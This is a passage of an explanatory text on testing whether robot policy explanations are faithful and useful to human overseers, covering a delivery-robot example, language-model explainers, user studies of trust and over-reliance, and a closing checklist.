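In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for such gaps itself. A robot arm learns its rewards from demonstrations, such as a person guiding the arm as it carries a cup past a laptop. If the distance to the laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the person may not care about it, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot says it is uncertain how to handle the distance and asks for new demonstrations that take the distance into account.

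In a study with 12 people, this request improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible results. Asking for more demonstrations without giving a reason made it worse by 0.018, and first showing people what the robot had learned made it worse by 0.016. The gain is small, and the researchers made sure the robot always named the right gap. Still, the result suggests that people correct a robot better when it names what it is unsure of than when they have to work it out from the robot's behaviour.

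After finding an error, the overseer has to decide whether the robot can keep running. A needless detour wastes a few minutes, so the robot can continue while someone counts blockages. If the error were sending the robot into crowds, the overseer would need to stop it before the count starts.

The repair should correct the source of the error. *Interactive Explanations* (2021) lets users fix a program's behaviour by editing its explanations, and reports that this made repairs quick. But if the overseer only changed the delivery robot's explanation from "I go round when the hall is busy" to "I go through", the 60% would still be in the robot's model. The planner would choose the detour again the next time it computed a policy, and any forecast based on the model would still be wrong.

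With the rate corrected to 20%, the planner sends the robot through the hall every day. If half of all trips are on busy days, the share of trips with a blockage rises from 5% to 15%, and the average disturbance rises from 0.2 to 0.6 points per trip. Whoever approved the old policy should see these figures before the new one runs.

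## Testing whether explanations are faithful and useful

Correcting the model gives the overseer a new policy and new explanations, and someone has to check those too. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the policy or reasoning it is meant to describe. A program can test faithfulness using only the model. Even a faithful explanation may not help anyone predict, judge or correct the robot, and only a test with people can show whether it does. Checking faithfulness first makes sense because an overseer who learns a false explanation well may do worse than one who ignores it.

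The examples here go back to the delivery robot's original model, in which people block a busy hall 60% of the time.

### Comparing a summary with the policy

Suppose someone summarises the robot's policy as "use the hall unless blocked, then wait". The summary gives the policy's action at the quiet depot and in both blocked states, but not at the busy depot, so it agrees with the policy in three of the four decision states, or 75%.

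But the robot doesn't visit these states equally often. If the hall is busy on half of all trips, an average trip includes 0.5 decisions at the quiet depot, 0.5 at the busy depot and 0.1 in the blocked state. An overseer who relied on the summary would correctly predict only 0.6 of these 1.1 decisions, or about 55%.

The tester should count visits under the robot's own policy. Counting visits by a robot that followed the summary would give 71% agreement, because the summary's mistake would lead that robot into busy halls, where it would get stuck and wait, and the summary is right about waiting.

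A tester can also let the robot follow the summary and measure how much reward it loses. The policy averages −3.9 per trip and the summary −4.8, a loss of 0.9. A different summary, "hall if quiet, round if busy, push through if blocked", shows why one measure isn't enough:

| Summary | States matched | Decisions matched | Loss per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, then wait if blocked | 75% | 55% | 0.9 |
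| Hall if quiet, round if busy, push through if blocked | 50% | 91% | 0.15 |

The second summary matches fewer states but does far better on the other two measures. It would still mislead a manager about the behaviour they may care about most, because it shows the robot pushing past people on 5% of trips when the real robot never does. With a different policy, the same kind of error could hide pushing that does happen. The overseer should therefore list the actions a summary must never get wrong, and the tester should check those separately.

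These measurements matter most when the summary imitates the policy. Saulières counts 54 works on policies that are readable by design and 34 on readable "surrogates", which learn to copy an opaque policy. Only a surrogate can differ from the policy that the robot runs. In an earlier survey, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) write that a surrogate learns only from the situations it has seen, so it may fail in new ones.

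One proposed remedy is VIPER, which trains decision trees mostly on critical states. It measures how critical a state is by the gap between the state's value and the value of its worst action. At the busy depot, this gap is 1.8, and multiplying it by 0.5 visits per trip gives the first summary's loss of 0.9.

### Checking the reasons

A why-explanation can name the right action but give a false reason. The robot takes the detour to avoid disturbing people in the busy hall, even though the detour is slower on average. The explanation "I'm going round because the busy hall is slower" would be plausible but false.

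The simplest test is to check every claim against the model. This catches the false claim about time and would also catch "to avoid a collision", because the model contains no collisions.

A stricter check is to change the cited reason and run the planner again. With the penalty for disturbance removed, the robot would take the hall and push through if blocked, at a cost of 2.6, so slowness was not the reason for the detour. When either of two causes would have been enough, as with the busy hall and the wet floor, the tester has to change both together.

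### Small changes to the model

A model's numbers are estimates, so small changes in them shouldn't change the explanation. An evaluator can test this by changing each number slightly, recomputing the policy and generating the explanation again. For example, if the blocking probability rises from 0.6 to 0.62, the detour's advantage grows from 1.8 to 1.96, and the explanation should still give the same reason.

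Some methods fail this kind of test. For instance, the unused 20-minute route from earlier examples was enough to change both the HIGHLIGHTS clips and the minimal proof for the detour.

An explanation that never changes is just as suspect. At a blocking probability of 0.38 the detour is better by 0.04, and at 0.37 the hall is better by 0.04. The robot's choice switches between these two probabilities, so the explanation has to switch too. Near such a tie, the most faithful explanation would also show that the decision was close.

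### Templates and language models

Once a program has found the right facts, it has to put them into words. One way is to use a template, a sentence with gaps, such as "Going round takes ___ minutes longer but avoids ___ waits among people." Each number filled in comes from a known place in the model, so an engineer can trace it. But a template works only for questions its designer foresaw, and the resulting sentences can be awkward, like the dementia prompter's sentence about 12.71 prompts.

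A language model can answer almost any question in fluent prose, but it can also add reasons that played no part in the planner's choice. Milani and colleagues warn that plausible explanations not based on the actual decision process may increase unfounded trust.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) simulated a medic and an engineer searching a grid of 20 rooms for victims, some of whom were under rubble. One version of the team explored every room before clearing any rubble, and another cleared rubble as soon as it found it. The researchers asked GPT-4 to explain single moves that either strategy could have produced.

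When the team's strategy was to explore first, GPT-4 identified it in none of the 20 test cases, even with samples of the team's behaviour. It explained the behaviour as an attempt to reach victims quickly, presumably because that is what a rescue team would normally do. A language model could likewise give the delivery robot's overseer the explanation "the hall is slower" simply because saving time is the usual reason for choosing a route.

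To fix this, the researchers trained a decision tree to copy the team's behaviour and gave the language model the path through the tree that led to the move. With this path, the model identified the strategy in 90% of the same cases, but it named the exact room or object the team was heading for in only 35%. The path also reduced the number of invented facts, whereas giving the model samples of behaviour sometimes produced more of them than giving it no information.

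This safeguard is incomplete because the text describes the tree, which only imitates the policy. If the tree matches 95% of the robot's decisions and the text describes the tree correctly 90% of the time, the text might be right about the robot in as few as 85% of cases. A tester therefore has to compare the final text with the policy as well as with the tree.

### Error rates with an exact answer key

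For small MDPs, a model checker can compute exact answers to compare with a language model's. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) uses this method to grade answers to questions such as which action is best, which is worst, how likely success is from a given state, and whether every successful route passes through that state. The tests focus on difficult cases, such as states where only one of several actions is good.

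They tested three language models with downloadable weights on seven MDPs:

| Answers from | Correct on difficult cases |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, which reasons step by step | 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70% |
| Random choice | 51% |
| Gemma 3 1B, a very small model | 43% |

Scores varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, but only 59% on scheduling jobs of uncertain length, where random answers scored 53%. The puzzle is famous, so it may well have appeared often in the model's training data. Someone who tested a language model only on textbook examples would greatly overestimate it.

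Even random answers scored exactly 0 or 100% on some of the detailed scores, so those scores seem to rest on very few questions. More capable models would probably do better overall. The test also covers only the facts a language model needs to explain the policy reliably. A model could get them right and still give a false reason.

In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) tested complete explanations of decisions made by Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible futures from the current state instead of solving the whole MDP. They saved the record of each search and had a language model, Llama 3.3, use it to answer questions about a character crossing slippery ice. Of 21 answers, 15 passed all the checks for mentions of the chosen action, the risks, and the action the user had asked about.

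These checks only establish that an answer mentions the right things, so a tester who searched only for keywords could miss contradictions and omissions like those in the paper's sample answer. That answer puts the risk of moving down at 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. It gives high risk as the reason for rejecting that move, yet the lower figure would make it much safer than the chosen move, whose risk is 58.4%. The answer also leaves out at least one available action without explaining why.

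### Safeguards for generated text

Lu and colleagues' system has a useful safeguard against missing evidence. A search spends little time on moves that look bad early on, so its record may contain almost nothing about the move in a "why not?" question. Before answering, the system checks whether the record is sufficient and runs more simulations from that point if necessary. This check, which used fixed rules and human input instead of the language model, was correct in all 21 cases.

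In *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, An, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a system that translates a question into logical statements about the task and uses these to collect evidence for its answer from the search record. This keeps the evidence consistent with the rules of the task. They report strong accuracy and factual consistency. Lu and colleagues object that an expert has to rewrite parts of such a system whenever the task changes, so they tried to do without the logic.

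For a robot whose planner already computes everything an explanation needs, a designer could combine the strengths of templates and language models:

1. The planner calculates the action values, reward components and expected visits.
2. A program selects the facts that answer the question.
3. The language model turns them into prose but leaves gaps for the numbers, which the program fills in.
4. Another program extracts each claim from the finished text and looks it up in the model.
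5. If any claim has no match, the robot uses a template instead.

The fourth step is the hardest because the program that extracts the claims can misread them. The suggested design is untested, but the language model only has to word the answer and never has to work out which action is best.

Testers should also vary the wording of the instructions. Zhang and colleagues changed the format of theirs in two ways, and explanations based on the tree's path still ranked best in most comparisons. Gross and Spieker caution that rewording a task description can change the scores in their test.

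Readers can't be relied on to spot invented facts in an explanation. Zhang and colleagues asked 29 participants to mark false or illogical statements in the explanations. Whether participants marked an explanation was not significantly related to whether it contained invented facts.

### Liking, trust and performance

Researchers often ask people how much they like an explanation, how much they trust the system, or how well they feel they understand it. These answers matter because people may ignore an explanation they dislike, but they don't show that the explanation helps an overseer do anything better.

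*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses the tone, length and format of an explanation to maximise the chance that the user will accept it. The system learns from what earlier users accepted or rejected. In a study with 32 people, AI experts and non-experts generally found the adapted explanations more suitable, while the four finance and management experts tended to find them less so. Even simple judgements were unreliable, as 12 of the 19 people who received a detailed explanation described it as a summary.

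Nothing directly steers such a system toward a true explanation over a false one that users like equally well. It could safely adjust the wording after another program had selected the facts, but it shouldn't select the facts itself.

*Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) scores an explanation by what the listener can do with it. A language model turns directions into guidance for a simulated traveller, and the score depends on whether the traveller arrives, how often it has to replan, and how long the explanation is. In the paper's experiments, people given good explanations took more direct routes and also found the explanations more helpful. How helpful people find an explanation can therefore match how well they perform with it, but researchers have to measure both to know whether it does.

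For an overseer, the equivalent tests follow from the decisions they make:

- **Predicting:** After reading the summary, can they tell what the robot will do in a situation that the summary didn't use as an example?
- **Judging:** If the designer entered the wrong weight on disturbance, do they notice that the policy doesn't suit the building?
- **Intervening:** If the sensor reports a busy hall that is actually empty, do they overrule the detour, and do they leave correct detours alone?

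Each test needs a comparison group that sees the same robot without the explanation.

A correct prediction does not always show that the predictor understands the reason for an action. Zhang and colleagues included a team that ignored its task and moved in a fixed pattern. GPT-4 saw samples of the team's behaviour and predicted its next move correctly 65% of the time, but never identified the reason for the move. People can do the same, so a tester should ask them both what the robot will do and why.

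### A faulty robot with good explanations

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, measured trust and performance together. People searched eight buildings in a simulated town with a robot that scanned each building first and called it safe or dangerous. They then decided whether to put on protective gear. Using the gear took extra time, but anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died and the team had to start again.

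Some participants had a robot that was always right, while others had one with a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen. The robot gave only its verdict, added its confidence ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), or listed what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected. Each person worked with one version for three missions, and the analysis covers 140 people.

With the faulty robot, the explanations made a large difference:

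| Faulty robot | Confidence | Sensor readings | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 97% | 94% | 52% |
| Correct decisions | 92% | 87% | 72% |
| Recommendations followed | 85% | 82% | 74% |
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 6.15 | 6.07 | 4.31 |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 5.51 | 5.71 | 3.66 |

The explanations worked because they helped people spot the robot's errors. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone might still pick up a hostile conversation. This conflict between the sensors also lowered the robot's confidence, so people could learn to put on the gear when it was low. With the perfect robot, which made no errors, explanations made no significant difference to any measure.

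The share of recommendations people followed doesn't show whether they rejected the wrong ones, but a rough calculation can. Wang and colleagues report that about one recommendation in six was wrong. If that held for every group, people who heard only the verdict followed about 57% of the wrong recommendations and 78% of the right ones, while those who heard the robot's confidence followed about 28% and 96%. These figures are approximate because people who died went back to buildings they already knew, but the explanations clearly seem to have improved people's judgement of when to follow the robot.

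The trust scores are more worrying, because people who received an explanation rated the faulty robot at about 6.1, almost as high as the 6.2 to 6.6 that the perfect robot received. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because the explanations made it more useful, which is reasonable. But the trust scores alone would hardly have shown which robot needed repair.

People's reports of their own understanding were misleading too. Those who heard only a percentage reported understanding how the robot made its decisions, although the percentage contained no information about how it worked. They had no way of knowing that the camera was at fault. The study didn't test their understanding, which it could have done by asking them which sensor was broken.

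### The format people prefer

*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) compared four ways of presenting the same policy, which controlled a simulated car on a three-lane motorway. Each of the 231 participants saw the policy as a decision tree, a plain paragraph, a simplified text with indentation, or a short program of if-else rules. All four versions were complete and accurate, so any difference in the results should come from the format.

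Participants watched a one-minute video of the car, then predicted what it would do next in four situations and rated their confidence. They answered the same questions again with the explanation in front of them. The researchers scored the change like this:

score = Σ c(after) × δ(after) − Σ c(before) × δ(before)

where δ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, c is the person's confidence from 0.2 to 1, and each sum covers the four questions. If someone's confidence in a correct answer rises from 0.4 to 0.8, they gain 0.4. If it rises by the same amount in a wrong answer, they lose 0.4. The score therefore penalises an explanation that makes people surer of a mistake.

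People who had the tree predicted best, answering about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than those with the simplified text and about 1.1 more than those with the plain paragraph. On the score above, the simplified text was 2.5 points below the tree and 1.4 points below the program.

By contrast, people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than either the tree or the program, and they found the program the hardest to use. Trust didn't differ significantly between the formats, so it didn't indicate which one worked best.

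Among participants with less computer science experience, the advantage of trees and programs over text shrank or reversed. One participant said the program made them "second guess" their first choice. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer science experience, so this part of the evidence is weaker. A designer should test the formats on the people who will oversee the robot, not on the engineers who built it.

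The video ended with the car either arriving safely or crashing. People who saw the crash viewed the system less favourably but predicted its behaviour no worse. An overseer's dislike of a system after an accident is therefore poor evidence that they have misunderstood it.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar split. People predicted the team's next move more accurately with explanations based on the tree's path than with ones based on samples of behaviour, but they didn't rate the path-based explanations as significantly more helpful. Some said the sample-based explanations didn't fit what the team was doing, but liked them as much or more because they could have been true of another strategy. People also predicted more accurately with the path-based text than with a template that listed the same decision rules, so careful wording can improve accuracy as well as please readers.

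### When an explanation makes people rely on a system too much

Over-reliance means accepting a system's decisions when one should reject them. Tambwekar and Gombolay cite earlier studies in which explanations caused over-reliance, and another in which more explainable methods could disrupt neurologists' decisions.

In this section's experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when they contained something a person could check, such as the faulty robot's conflicting sensor readings. Explanations that contained only a conclusion were riskier. For example, the treasure-hunting drones' comparison of results got people to obey but gave them nothing to check.

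A test of over-reliance has to include wrong decisions. Suppose an overseer watches 20 of the delivery robot's detours, and in five of them the sensor wrongly reported that the hall was busy. An overseer who accepts all 20 is right 75% of the time and would look like a satisfied user, but has caught none of the faults. The tester should record both the share of wrong decisions that people accept and the share of right decisions that they reject. A good explanation lowers the first without raising the second much.

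### A checklist

| Failure | How it shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The summary is wrong in common situations | It matches most states but few of the decisions actually made | Add the missing condition, such as "busy" |
| The summary is wrong about a rare but serious action | The loss is small, but the summary misdescribes an action on the overseer's list | Describe that situation separately and allow no errors there |
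| The text describes an imitation of the policy | It matches the surrogate but not the robot | Run the surrogate itself, or compare the text with the policy |
| The reason is invented | The claim has no match in the model, or changing the cited reason leaves the choice the same | Give the language model the planner's facts and reject unmatched claims |
| The numbers conflict | The same quantity appears with two values | Let a program insert the numbers |
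| The evidence is missing | The answer skips an available action, or few simulations support it | Run more simulations, or admit that the planner hardly examined the action |
| The explanation is unstable | It changes when the policy and values barely do | Remove its dependence on unused actions and on the wording of instructions |
| People like it but don't learn from it | Ratings are high and predictions are poor | Choose the format by test results |
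| People only feel that they understand | They report understanding but can't locate a fault | Show the observations behind the decision and ask them to diagnose an error |
| People rely on the robot too much | They accept planted errors nearly as often as correct decisions | Add evidence they can check, and practise with planted errors |
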